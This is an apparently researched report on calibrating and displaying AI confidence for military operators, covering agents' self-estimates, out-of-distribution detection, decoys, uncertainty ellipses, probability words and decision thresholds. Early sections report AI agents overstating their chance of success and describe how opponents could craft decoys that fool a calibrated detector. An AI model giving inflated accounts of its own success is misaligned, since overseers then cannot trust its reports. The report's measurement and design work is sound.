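The AUROC column is the more discouraging one, because averages are easy to correct. Platt scaling, which is similar to temperature scaling but can shift scores as well as stretch them, reduced the ECE for GPT-5.2-Codex to 0.01. It can't raise the AUROC, which stayed at 0.58. An operator would see well-calibrated scores, most of them probably close to 35%, but would still have little idea which tasks had failed.

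Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking it whether the work was correct, lowered its overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates dropped about as much on good work as on bad, so they became better calibrated but no better at separating the two. The other two models' estimates dropped more on bad work than on good, but with so few tasks the difference could be chance. Agents that gave an estimate before any work began were slightly better at separating successes from failures than agents that had seen the result, but this difference was also within the margin of error.

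Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates partway through each task, which is what a live confidence display would show. Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, and by about the same amount whether the task later succeeded or failed. A supervisor would therefore have had little reason to step in because of the drop.

Smaller models, which can run on local hardware when a connection is poor, may be more overconfident. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to predict their success on computer tasks from the description alone. GLM-5.2, a large open-weights model, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points. Two models with 9 billion parameters did worse, one overestimating by 22 to 24 points and the other by 38 to 41. One of these two predicted an 88% chance of success on a task it failed in all 32 attempts.

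Training can help with part of the problem. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding an agent for stating confidence that matched its results. In a simulated text environment, the agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, without becoming worse at them, but it did not learn to tell which attempts at a given task would fail. Similarly, the drone's planner might know that following vehicles through towns usually goes badly but not notice that today's pursuit is going badly. All these experiments used software or text tasks with clear outcomes, and newer models may do better, but nothing in the experiments suggests that a developer can skip the measurement.

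### Unfamiliar vehicles, decoys and deception

A classifier gives a vehicle that isn't on its list the name of one that is. Shaya tested a milder version of this problem, in which the network had seen every type of vehicle but lacked images of some types at the angle used in the test. At a 45-degree gap, the network identified those types correctly 22% of the time when it had no images of any type at the test angle. When it had images of the other types at that angle, its accuracy on the missing types fell to 9%, and it gave 90% of their images the name of a type it had seen at that angle. It was right about 69% of the time on the other types, so an operator could easily have concluded that it worked well at that angle.

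Developers can add a separate check for unfamiliar input. The simplest version flags any input with low confidence, on the assumption that unknown objects receive low confidence. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, points out that images made to fool a network can receive high confidence although they belong to no known class. Other methods compare the network's internal response to an image with its responses to training images, and the survey reports that one of these methods rejected many of the fooling images.

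The checks work best on objects that look unfamiliar. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) measures how much a network's output changes when small disturbances are added to its parameters. This measure separates many unknown objects from known ones but may fail when an unknown object closely resembles a known class. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) describes the same problem with confidence thresholds. Decoys belong to this difficult group because their makers design them to look like the real thing.

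Deception also undermines calibration in a way that fog does not, because calibration is an average over a collection of cases and in war the opponent chooses some of them. Suppose a detector is right about 90 of every 100 vehicles that it marks 90%. An opponent who discovers what the other ten have in common can produce more vehicles like them, and the label will still show 90% while its accuracy falls towards zero. Recalibrating on old data does not prevent this. If a network also bases its answer partly on the surrounding ground, as Shaya's did, an opponent might change the label by parking the vehicle somewhere else.

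Some warnings don't depend on the network. Shaya proposes comparing the radar's known viewing angle with the nearest angle in the reference library for each candidate vehicle, and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. Software could apply a similar rule to a new sensor or an untested season. Such rules don't use the image, so they can't detect a decoy or be affected by one.

### Showing, coarsening or withholding the score

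The argument for withholding an uncalibrated score is that a percentage looks precise, and the operator has no way to know if the developer never checked it. A falsely high number gives the operator a reason to skip the check that would have exposed the mistake. Radar target recognition seems poorly placed to provide calibrated scores, since *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists uncertainty estimates and the detection of unfamiliar inputs as future tasks.

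Withholding the score has drawbacks too. The soldier then relies on the system's overall reliability, which may be just as misleading in the field. The software also still uses the score to decide which detections appear on the map, so a bad score still affects what the soldier sees.

Coarse levels such as "high" and "low" are a reasonable compromise when a score ranks outputs well but its numbers are inaccurate, because they keep the ranking and drop the false precision. They don't help when the score can't rank outputs. Labelling the coding agents' work "high" or "low" would have misled a supervisor almost as much as the percentages did, and the Air Force's recogniser would still have received a "high".

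A warning of unfamiliar input means only that the developer's test results may not apply. It is useful even when the confidence score is good, because it shows operators when to stop trusting the score. The warning has to be rare enough that operators still notice it. They must not treat its absence as proof that the input is familiar, because the system can easily miss unfamiliar vehicles that closely resemble known ones.

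The choice should follow from test results in the conditions of use:

| What the tests show | Reasonable display |
|---|---|
| The score is calibrated and separates right from wrong | The percentage, with a warning when conditions leave the tested range |
| The score separates right from wrong, but its numbers are off | A recalibrated percentage or, until there is one, coarse levels with the measured accuracy of each |
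| The score is calibrated but barely separates right from wrong | The overall accuracy for these conditions, with no score for each case |
| The score does neither, or nobody has tested it in these conditions | No score, and a plain statement that the output is untested here |

### Tests before a score goes on screen

A developer would first have to test the whole system as the operator will use it, with the display cut-off in place. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reports that common test procedures measure accuracy and calibration on different sets of detections, so the combined results may not describe any system that will be used. The definition of a correct detection should also match the operator's purpose. The mix of hostile and friendly vehicles in the test should resemble the mission's, or the score will need to be corrected for the difference.

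The developer then needs to break the results down by sensor, weather, scene, viewing angle, and target class and size, because a good average can hide poor results for a particular combination. Estimating an accuracy of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes roughly 250 independent outputs. Two sensors, three kinds of weather and four viewing angles make 24 combinations, which would require about 6,000 labelled detections for the scores near 80% alone. Successive frames of the same truck don't count as independent. Shaya avoided splitting the images at random for a similar reason. Pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, and a random split would put them in both the training set and the test set.

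Few developers will fill every cell, and the warning belongs in the empty ones. Alongside ECE, the report for each cell should give the AUROC, the number of missed targets and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin with enough samples. Shaya's test with the vehicle blacked out requires only one extra training run and can reveal that a detector recognises the field instead of the vehicle.

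Developers should test the classifier on vehicles missing from its training set and on decoys built by people trying to fool it, and count the wrong labels given with high confidence. If an agent predicts whether its plans will succeed, the developer has to run each plan to the end several times to learn whether the score distinguishes a bad attempt from a hard task.

The tests need repeating for each new version of the software, even if little seems to have changed. The accuracy of Lee and Kim's second radar network on the test images fell from 93% to 76% in the last training pass.

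## Numbers, words, icons and ellipses on tactical displays

Once a developer trusts a confidence score or a covariance enough to show it, a designer has to decide how to display it. The soldier's map has to show uncertainty about both the vehicle's position and its identity. The software can show uncertainty about position by outlining the area where the vehicle probably is. Uncertainty about identity has no natural shape on a map, so designers have tried percentages, phrases, blurred or faded icons, and the categories of standard military symbols.

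### Turning a covariance into an ellipse

On a flat map, the covariance from a tracking filter contains three distinct numbers: the variances of the east–west and north–south errors, and a third that describes how those errors vary together. If both variances are 500 square metres, the standard deviation is about 22 metres in each direction, and the outline is a circle when the errors are unrelated. If the third number is 400 square metres, an error to the east usually comes with an error to the north, and the outline becomes a narrow ellipse pointing north-east.

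To draw the ellipse, the software finds the two perpendicular directions in which the errors are uncorrelated (the eigenvectors of the matrix) and the variance along each (the eigenvalues). In this example the variances are 900 and 100 square metres, so the one-sigma ellipse extends 30 metres from its centre along the long axis and 10 metres along the short one. Multiplying both lengths by k gives the k-sigma ellipse.

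If the errors are Gaussian and the covariance is right, the chance that the vehicle is inside the k-sigma ellipse is:

P = 1 − e^(−k²/2)

The formula is simple because the squared distance from the centre, measured in standard deviations, is the sum of two squared Gaussian errors, and the chance that this sum exceeds k² is e^(−k²/2).

| Ellipse | Chance the vehicle is inside | Reach along long and short axes | Area compared with one-sigma |
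|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sigma | 39% | 30 m and 10 m | 1 |
| 1.18 sigma | 50% | 35 m and 12 m | 1.4 |
| 2 sigma | 86% | 60 m and 20 m | 4 |
| 2.45 sigma | 95% | 73 m and 24 m | 6 |
| 3.03 sigma | 99% | 91 m and 30 m | 9.2 |

Many people have learned that one standard deviation covers 68% of cases and two cover 95%. Those figures apply to one dimension. The percentages are lower in two dimensions because the vehicle's position can also be off along the second axis. A soldier who reads a one-sigma ellipse as a 68% region expects the vehicle to be inside it about two times in three, but it will be there only two times in five. The display needs to show which ellipse it uses, because a three-sigma ellipse has nine times the area of a one-sigma ellipse drawn from the same estimate.

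An ellipse also can't represent every kind of position uncertainty. If the road forks behind the hill, the vehicle is on one branch or the other. An ellipse fitted to both possible positions would be centred in the field between them, where the vehicle almost certainly is not.

### Tests with submarine officers

Submarine crews work with large errors in the estimated positions of other vessels because they mostly use passive sonar, which only listens. It gives the bearing of a noise over time, but the crew needs the other vessel's range, course and speed. Many combinations of the three fit the same bearings, and range is usually the least certain. The officer in charge can manoeuvre and take more bearings to narrow the possibilities, but taking too long gives the other vessel time to detect the submarine or leave the area.

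*Effects of Graphic and Verbal Probability Information on Command Decision Making* (Kirschenbaum and Arruda, 1994) compared graphic and verbal descriptions of uncertainty. Sixteen experienced submarine officers acted as commanders in eight simulated scenarios, four with each format. Their range estimates were better with graphics than with words only when the ocean was noisy and the system had modelled the environment properly. Their confidence did not reliably differ between formats.

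Later papers, including one by Kirschenbaum herself, cite this experiment in favour of graphics without mentioning the conditions. Those conditions make sense, because in quiet water there may be too little uncertainty for the display format to matter, and if the model of the environment is wrong, a clear picture of its output won't help.

Kirschenbaum and colleagues then tested a more general idea, that uncertainty is easiest to use when it is displayed in the same form as the problem. A question about location would call for a spatial display, and a question about timing for an animated one. They cite an earlier experiment on predicting when a ship would reach a pier. Under the hardest conditions, an animated display of uncertainty improved performance, while spatial and numeric displays did not.

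In their own experiment, fifteen lieutenants who taught at the US Navy's submarine school had to decide when they knew enough about a contact's position to fire a torpedo. Each worked through one scenario with the alternative solutions in a table and another with a spatial display, which drew the alternatives on the plots. The hit rate was 80% with the spatial display and 62% with the table. The format made no difference to the seven officers who taught the tactics the task required. The other eight, who taught subjects such as navigation, hit 75% of the time with the spatial display, close to the tactics instructors' 84%.

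The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. Fifteen officers with two scenarios each make 30 runs, but the paper's 27 hits and 10 misses add up to 37. A plain chi-square test of 80% against 62% on so few runs gives a value between 1 and 2, but the paper reports 6.5. Significance at the 5% level requires about 3.8. The spatial display also contained somewhat more information than the table, which may explain some of the benefit. One of its plots graded every possible solution, while the table listed only the most likely ones.

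The officers talked aloud as they worked, and the researchers counted remarks about things the officers had to infer because the screen did not show them directly. These made up 31% of remarks with the table and 27% with the spatial display. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it gives some support to the idea behind the experiment, that a picture saves people from converting numbers into positions in their heads.

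Unlike the two experiments above, *Graphic Representations of Uncertainty within Sub-Surface Environments* (Brolese, 2005) compared different sizes of ellipse. In it, 24 university students tracked an enemy submarine and decided when to fire. They saw ellipses that held 50%, 75%, 95% or 99% of the probability, a dot with no ellipse, or a table. The six displays produced similar results on most measures, except when the students estimated the shortest and longest range at which the enemy might be. The 99% and 95% ellipses then gave the best balance between bounds that contained the true range and bounds that were not too wide.

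A large ellipse might help with that question because the students could read their bounds directly from the edge of a 99% ellipse. With a 50% ellipse, they would have had to mentally enlarge it to about 2.6 times its length. Brolese's result supports 95% or 99% outlines for a crew that needs to know how close an enemy could be, but it doesn't show that the students fired at better moments.

### Mistaking the outline for a boundary

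The vehicle is almost as likely to be just outside an ellipse as just inside it, but a firm line suggests that the likelihood drops sharply at the edge. *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* (2020) describes research in which people misread hurricane maps in this way. Forecasters draw a "cone of uncertainty" that covers about two-thirds of the storm's possible tracks. Viewers tend to think places outside the cone are safe, although the storm still has a substantial chance of reaching them.

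A soldier could make the same mistake with a two-sigma ellipse. The vehicle will be outside it about one time in seven, even if the filter's covariance is perfect, so the ellipse is no evidence that a friendly patrol 10 metres beyond it is safe. The ellipse also shows uncertainty only about the position of the vehicle's centre, and doesn't account for the vehicle's size or the reach of a weapon's blast.

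Designers can soften the edge by fading the fill outwards or by drawing a 50% outline inside a 95% one. Fading makes it harder to read off a bound, the task Brolese's students did best with the large ellipses. Two labelled outlines keep the bounds and show that probability falls off gradually, but they double the number of lines on a map that may hold thirty contacts. Kirschenbaum and colleagues raise the problem of overlapping areas in crowded coastal waters, but they did not test it, as their scenarios had only one contact each.

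Shading can also distort decisions by steering people away from uncertain areas. In the 2020 paper's helicopter experiment, people chose landing sites on a map of mountainous terrain, sometimes with a dotted texture over areas where the data were uncertain. Showing the uncertainty did not change how often they chose correctly. But when two sites were equally good answers, people more often avoided the uncertain one, even though this meant a worse landing distance, which was supposed to matter just as much. The paper attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh possible losses more heavily than equal gains. On a tactical map, the same tendency could lead a planner to take a worse route because the better one crosses a shaded patch.

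### Icons and numbers for identity

Designers have often shown uncertainty about a contact's identity by altering its icon. *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), a review for the Australian military, describes an early series of icons by Finger and Bisantz. The series blended a "hostile" icon with a "friendly" one in thirteen steps, so that a contact with an even chance of being either looked like a mixture of both. People understood the steps. In a task identifying radar contacts, those who saw only these degraded icons did better than those who saw a number, with or without a degraded icon.

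That result favours icons, but later experiments mostly found that the choice of format matters little. *Displaying uncertainty* (2005) reports three experiments in which people bought simulated stocks whose profitability was uncertain. They saw the probability as a blurred or coloured icon, a phrase, a number or a combination of these. Format made few differences to their results, but they did better when the display divided the probability scale into more steps.

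In a fourth experiment in the series, people showed what each icon, phrase or number meant to them by producing a membership function, a curve that shows how well the display fits each probability from 0 to 100%. A phrase such as "likely" might fit 70% very well, 55% partly and 20% not at all. The curves were very similar across formats and people, which suggests that people may treat even an exact number as a rough range. This tendency would help explain why replacing a number with an icon with equally fine steps changed so little.

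The stock task had clear payoffs and no moving targets. Bisantz, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Uncertainty Visualizations for a Dynamic Decision-Making Task*, used something closer to air defence. In their game, objects moved towards a city, and players decided whether to destroy each one before it arrived. Some were missiles and others were birds or planes. The game told players how sure it was of each object's identity in several ways:

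- a solid icon of the most likely type
- an icon of the most likely type, more transparent when the classification was less certain
- an icon whose transparency depended on the probability that the object was a missile

A fourth version let players switch between these displays. The icons appeared with or without a numeric probability beside them. Players did best when they could switch, and the numbers had little effect. When probabilities were available in any form, players fired while objects were farther from the city and less likely to be missiles.

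The two uses of transparency behave differently when the probability is near 50%. If an object is either a missile or a plane, and its probability of being a missile drops from 55% to 45%, a display of the most likely type replaces a faint missile icon with a faint plane icon, so a small change in the evidence causes a large visual change. A display of the missile probability only makes the icon slightly fainter. This is better for a player who only has to decide whether to shoot, but it doesn't help an operator who also needs to tell a bird from an airliner.

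Fading an icon can also hide the contacts that most need a second look. In a study by MacEachren and others, people rated six ways of drawing uncertainty by how intuitive they were. Fuzziness came first, followed by location, colour value (how light or dark a colour is), arrangement and size, with transparency last. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (2024), Gardony, Whitig and Okano cite that ranking but point out that such effects could make the box around a target harder to see. Blurring an icon on a flat map is less of a problem, because the soldier isn't looking through it at a person.

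### Where to put the confidence

If the icon itself doesn't show the agent's confidence, a soldier's tablet can show it as a number beside the icon, either all the time or only when the soldier asks for it. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* compared probability labels that were always visible with dots that showed the probability only when the user hovered over them. Users understood the situation better with the labels. The sample was small, and the experiment compared only these two designs, so it doesn't show how many labels a map can hold before it becomes cluttered.

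Gardony and colleagues tested a headset display that put an estimate of whether a target was an enemy above the box marking it. Active-duty soldiers in virtual reality watched a figure walk towards them and decided from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. In one condition they saw only the box. In the others, a simulated aid added a bar or a row of ten dots that filled as the figure looked more likely to be an enemy. The dots were based on a finding from health and weather communication that many people understand "8 out of 10" better than "80%". The estimate updated ten times a second and became steadier as the figure approached.

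The researchers expected the displays to improve accuracy, and the dots to work best. The data they kept, from 29 soldiers, gave little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate. The pattern of errors did change for distant figures in unmixed camouflage. With the box alone, about 18% of the soldiers' "enemy" decisions were wrong, against 38% of their "friendly" ones, which fits training that stresses avoiding friendly fire. That 18% rose to 33% with the dots and 39% with the bar, although the interval printed beside the bar's figure doesn't contain it, so either the figure or the interval must be a mistake.

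Gardony and colleagues interpret the change as greater trust in the aid when targets are hard to see. It could also mean more friends labelled as enemies. The intervals for the box and the dots overlap, so the estimates are too uncertain to settle the matter. They are still a reason to look at each kind of error separately when comparing formats, because a display can reduce the number of missed enemies but increase the number of friends killed by mistake, leaving the total number of errors unchanged.

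### Military symbols as confidence levels

NATO's standard for map symbols, APP-6, includes coarse levels of confidence about identity. Besides "friend", "hostile", "neutral" and "unknown", it has "assumed friend" and "suspect". An operator uses "assumed friend" for a contact that seems friendly from its characteristics, behaviour or origin but lacks firm identification, and "suspect" for one that seems to be an enemy on similar evidence. Recent versions of the standard give both the shape of the more certain category with a dashed outline, so a suspect contact appears as a dashed version of the hostile diamond.

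Five of the categories form a rough scale, from "hostile" through "suspect", "unknown" and "assumed friend" to "friend". "Neutral" doesn't fit on it, because an operator can be certain that a contact is neutral. "Pending" doesn't fit either, because it marks a contact that nobody has evaluated yet. A designer who converts a classifier's output into these symbols has to keep "pending" separate from "unknown", since an operator may need to start identifying a pending contact but look for better evidence about an unknown one.

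Operators already know the symbols, can use them on a crowded map, and can say them over a radio. But the categories depend on kinds of evidence and local rules, and the standard attaches no percentages to them. If one developer's software shows "suspect" above 60% and another's above 80%, the same contact can have different symbols on two allied screens. A contact's symbol may also flicker when its score hovers around the cut-off. A developer can reduce this by requiring a higher score to enter a category than to stay in it, but the symbol will then sometimes lag behind the evidence.

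A single category also combines different reasons for doubt. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, lists four that a system has to handle when it merges evidence from several sources: the evidence may be imprecise, it may belong to a different object (for example, after two tracks pass close together), sources may contradict each other, and the true identity may not be on the system's list. A sharper image wouldn't correct a mix-up between two vehicles' records. Where the map has room, "suspect, sources disagree" would be more useful than "suspect" alone.

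In *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario*, 22 experienced air-defence operators used such categories in a scenario with 119 targets. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other saw semi-transparent circles for uncertain positions and lines whose thickness showed the accuracy of values such as altitude. According to Chung and Wark, the second group needed fewer attempts to settle on an identification and labelled more targets hostile or suspect. The additional labels are an improvement only if they are correct, and the 2020 paper on helicopter landings lists this experiment among those in which accuracy did not change.

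### Words for probability

Intelligence organisations use words for probability and assign a range of percentages to each. The table gives three such lexicons: the British "yardstick", the scale of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and NATO's. The last column shows the median interpretation in an experiment with Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets, reported in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025).

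| Term | UK | US | NATO | Dutch median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to 5% | 1–5% | – | 30% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | – | under 10% | 10% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 20–45% | 10–40% | 30% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | – | – | 60% |
| Even chance | – | 45–55% | 40–60% | 50% |
| Likely | 55–75% | 55–80% | 60–90% | 70% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | – | over 90% | 85% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | 95–99% | – | 95% |

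A drone's confidence of 80% would be "highly likely" on the British scale and "likely" on NATO's. An officer who had learned the NATO scale would take "highly likely" on a British display to mean more than 90%. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges, so no word covers a classifier's confidence of 77% unless the designer closes the gap.

Dhami and colleagues gave 62 people three charts, each linking twelve individuals to an insurgent group, and asked how likely each individual was to be a member. One chart described the links with words from the lexicons. The other two used the darkness or thickness of the lines to show the strength of the evidence. The participants were not native English speakers, so they are a reasonable stand-in for many users of a shared NATO system.

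Participants' median interpretations were close to the official ranges for common terms such as "likely", but not for "realistic possibility", which had a median of 60% even though the British scale places it below an even chance. The median for "remote chance" was 30%, the same as for "unlikely" and three times as high as for "highly unlikely", and individual answers ranged from 5% to 65%. A warning that a strike has "a remote chance" of hitting civilians could therefore mean very different things to two people in the same headquarters.

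Dhami and colleagues gave participants no legend for the lines, to find out whether they would agree on which lines meant a higher probability. Of the participants, 93% took thicker lines to mean a higher probability, but only 81% took darker lines that way. The researchers then measured how closely people's estimates followed the intended probabilities, ignoring direction. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, words scored 0.80, darkness 0.77 and thickness 0.72, and only the difference between words and thickness was statistically significant. Direction matters on a working map, though, because an operator who read the shading backwards would take high probabilities for low ones, so the visual formats would need a legend.

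Each person's estimates were also most consistent with words. When the same item appeared twice under different labels, people gave the same estimate 84% of the time with words, 63% with darkness and 54% with thickness. People disagreed widely with one another in all three formats, and the amount of disagreement did not differ significantly between formats.

The experiment did not include percentages, because intelligence organisations have long resisted them. Their reasons include a belief that analysis is an art and a concern that readers need to be good with numbers. Those reasons apply less to an automated system, which has already computed a percentage. Converting it into a word discards detail, and the reader then has to convert the word back. Printing the official range next to each word may not solve this, since Dhami and colleagues cite evidence that assigning ranges has done little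 to change what people understand. People find it hard to put aside the meanings they already attach to familiar words.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how reviewers count results. In an experiment by Leitner and Buttenfield, people used a map to choose sites for a conservation area, which was easy, and for an airport, which was hard. Chung and Wark report that showing uncertainty with texture or with lighter and darker colours improved the easy choice but made no difference to the hard one. The helicopter paper cites the same experiment as a case where accuracy stayed the same. A reviewer who tallies experiments as "effect" or "no effect" will miss that the result depended on the task.

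Experiments on format also make different comparisons, such as a number against a bar showing the same probability, or either one against no summary. O'Brien and Arkin made both comparisons in *An Analysis of Displays for Probabilistic Robotic Mission Verification Results*. They asked people whether to send a robot on a dangerous mission or leave it to a human team. Everyone could see a detailed graph of the robot's chance of success under different limits on time and distance. Three groups also received a summary, shown as a percentage, a bar, or a symbol (a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a question mark).

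In scenarios where success was either certain or impossible, the groups with a summary made 3 wrong decisions out of 96, and the group without one made 5 out of 27. Whether the summary was a percentage, bar or symbol made almost no difference, but with only nine to eleven people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate one. None of the summaries saved time overall, because people also looked at the detailed graph. The summaries mainly kept people from misreading the graph or combining its parts wrongly.

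Fine steps don't always matter. O'Brien and Arkin's question mark appeared both for missions with a 30% chance of success and for missions with a 70% chance, which often call for different decisions. People who had the question mark still decided much as the others did, probably because they could find the percentage on the graph. In the stock experiments, the display was presumably the main source of the probability, and coarser steps hurt. Precision matters most when the display is the operator's only source and the probability is close to the decision threshold. If a soldier may act only above 90%, an easy-to-read icon that looks the same from 80% to 100% doesn't show whether the threshold has been met.

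The task of judging position favours pictures more clearly than the task of judging identity does, at least for people who have had little practice in converting tables into maps. To judge identity, an operator can read a percentage next to an icon without converting it into a location. That may be why format makes less difference in the experiments on identity.

There is little evidence that time pressure favours graphics, although people can take in a colour faster than a sentence. The helicopter paper cites an experiment by Cheong and others in which people decided under time pressure whether to evacuate from a forest fire. They judged most accurately when the uncertainty was shown in different colours, rather than by text, outlines, transparency or shades of one colour. In the helicopter experiment, neither time pressure nor the display of uncertainty changed accuracy. Unlike Cheong's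 experiment, which compared several ways of showing uncertainty, it compared one way with not showing uncertainty at all.

Players in the missile-defence game did best when they could switch displays, but Chung and Wark describe an experiment that suggests caution in letting operators choose their own. In that experiment, by Omodei and others, people who received more detailed information made worse decisions but rated their own performance higher. Omodei and colleagues conjectured that, under time pressure, those people tried to gather everything available instead of attending to what mattered. A choice between three simple views of the same objects may help, while a menu of map layers may not. Designers have to measure decisions to find out, because operators' own opinions can be wrong. In other map studies that Chung and Wark cite, users preferred colour saturation for showing uncertainty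 even though they performed poorly with it.

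## How an ideal operator would use a displayed probability

An operator who sees a probability on a display has to decide what to do about it. Decision theory describes what someone would choose if they understood the number perfectly and wanted to keep the average loss from mistakes as low as possible. Real operators often depart from this ideal, but it gives a standard for judging their decisions. A designer can also use it to work out in advance whether a display could help at all.

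### The decision threshold

The soldier watching the drone's screen can engage the vehicle or hold fire. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing, a wrongful engagement costs F, and failing to engage a hostile vehicle costs M. If the vehicle is hostile with probability p, engaging costs (1 − p) × F on average and holding fire costs p × M. Engaging is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

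p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a wrongful engagement is nine times as bad as a missed one, F is 9, M is 1 and the threshold is 90%. When the probability that the vehicle is hostile is 80%, the expected harm is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from engaging and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from holding fire. The soldier should hold fire even though the vehicle is probably hostile.

The best decision depends only on the relative size of the costs. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that multiplying every cost by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best decision unchanged. If correct decisions also have costs, F becomes the extra cost of engaging a vehicle that isn't hostile, and M the extra cost of not engaging one that is. For example, if a correct strike uses up a missile worth 0.2, M falls to 0.8 and the threshold rises to about 92%.

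The gains and losses from each decision can change from one case to the next. In an example from Elkan, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card transaction and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a transaction earns the bank 2% of the amount if it is legitimate and loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 transaction when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 transaction when it is above about 4%. Similarly, the soldier's threshold should be lower if the vehicle is driving towards a friendly convoy and higher if it is parked in a market.

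The aid can't determine how bad each kind of error would be. Doctors use the same kind of threshold to decide when to treat a patient without further tests, and *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to set it. The threshold varies with how ill the patient is and how individual doctors weigh risks and benefits. Two soldiers who see the same 85% may therefore act differently even if both read it correctly.

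### Correcting for the base rate

A calibrated 80% applies to the mix of vehicles in the developer's test. Suppose the test included 500 hostile vehicles and 500 others, and the aid showed "hostile, 80%" for 200 of the hostile ones and 50 of the others. The 80% is calibrated because 200 of those 250 vehicles were hostile. The aid showed it for 40% of the hostile vehicles and 10% of the others, so the likelihood ratio is 4.

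On a road where one vehicle in ten is hostile, 1,000 vehicles would include 100 hostile ones and 900 others. At the same rates, the aid would show 80% for 40 hostile vehicles and 90 others, and only 31% of those 130 would be hostile. The general rule uses odds, which are p ÷ (1 − p):

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Here the odds start at 1 to 9 and become 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The table shows how the base rate changes the meaning of a displayed probability that the developer calibrated on an even mix.

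| Share of vehicles that are hostile | What a displayed 80% means | Displayed confidence needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 25% | 57% | 96.4% |
| 10% | 31% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 4% | 99.9% |

Elkan proves an equivalent formula, assuming that only the base rate has changed. Hostile and non-hostile vehicles must each look as they did in the test. A move to a new area often breaks this assumption. If many civilians there drive old military trucks, the aid might show 80% for 20% of non-hostile vehicles instead of 10% of them. The likelihood ratio would fall to 2, and the corrected probability would be 18% instead of 31%. The formula also assumes the original probability is correct, so it can't fix poor calibration.

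A rough estimate of the base rate can be enough to decide. If between 5% and 20% of vehicles are hostile, a displayed 80% corresponds to a probability between 17% and 50%, and the soldier should hold fire throughout that range. The display needs to state which base rate the software used, because a soldier who corrected an already corrected figure would turn the 31% into about 5%.

### Combining the aid's evidence with the operator's

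The soldier may also have watched the vehicle through binoculars. If half the vehicles are hostile and the soldier's own observations suggest a 70% chance that this one is, the odds are 7 to 3. Multiplying by the aid's likelihood ratio of 4 gives 28 to 3, or 90%. That just passes the threshold for engaging, although neither judgement did so alone.

The multiplication is valid only if the soldier's evidence and the aid's are independent given the vehicle's true identity. Among hostile vehicles, those that look hostile to the soldier must be no more likely than the rest to look hostile to the aid, and the same must hold among vehicles that are not hostile. If the soldier and the aid both used the same image, multiplying counts some of the evidence twice. If the soldier noticed nothing that the aid had not already accounted for correctly, the probability stays at 80% and the soldier should hold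 fire.

An ideal operator also counts the base rate only once. If one vehicle in ten is hostile and neither judgement allows for this, the combined probability is 51%. If the soldier's 70% already allows for it, the combined probability is again 90%.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats an AI's advice as independent when the two actually share evidence. When they share little, the advice helps even though the person counts the shared evidence twice. With a moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and the AI has to become considerably better before its advice helps. With a large overlap, the best option is always for either the person or the AI to decide alone. The researchers also argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, provided it draws on a fixed pool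 of sources. The soldier would therefore still need to know what a more accurate aid had looked at.

Calibration on both sides does not solve the problem. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider fixed rules that turn several calibrated probabilities into one yes-or-no answer, such as averaging them or following the most confident source. They prove that any such rule will sometimes be less accurate than the worst of its sources, unless it practically always follows the same one. An invented set of 100 vehicles shows how this can happen:

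| Vehicles | Aid | Soldier |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% sure, always right | 80% sure, always right |
| 10 | 80% sure, always wrong | 60% sure, always right |
| 10 | 60% sure, always right | 80% sure, always wrong |
| 40 | 60% sure, right on 20 | 60% sure, same answers as the aid |

The aid and the soldier are both calibrated, and each is right on 70 vehicles. Following whichever is more confident gives only 60 right answers, because the more confident one is wrong whenever they disagree. Someone who had seen this table would follow the less confident one and get 80 right. The aid's 80% is accurate on average, but it is no longer accurate when the soldier's opinion is also known.

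Peng and colleagues find that judgements can be combined more safely if they rest on independent evidence or if there is data on how they are related. Their theorem also has one exception, which is that a calibrated source can safely overrule the other when it is completely certain, because it is then always right. Even 95% confidence does not guarantee that overruling is safe.

### When the number is worth having

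The value of information is the reduction in average loss that a person could achieve by using it perfectly. It can't be negative, because an ideal operator can always ignore the information, but it can easily be zero. Suppose that half the vehicles are hostile, the soldier should fire only if the probability that a vehicle is hostile is above 90%, and the soldier has only the display to go on. Without the display, the soldier should always hold fire. In every 100 vehicles, 50 hostile ones then escape, for a total loss of 50 if each escape counts as 1.

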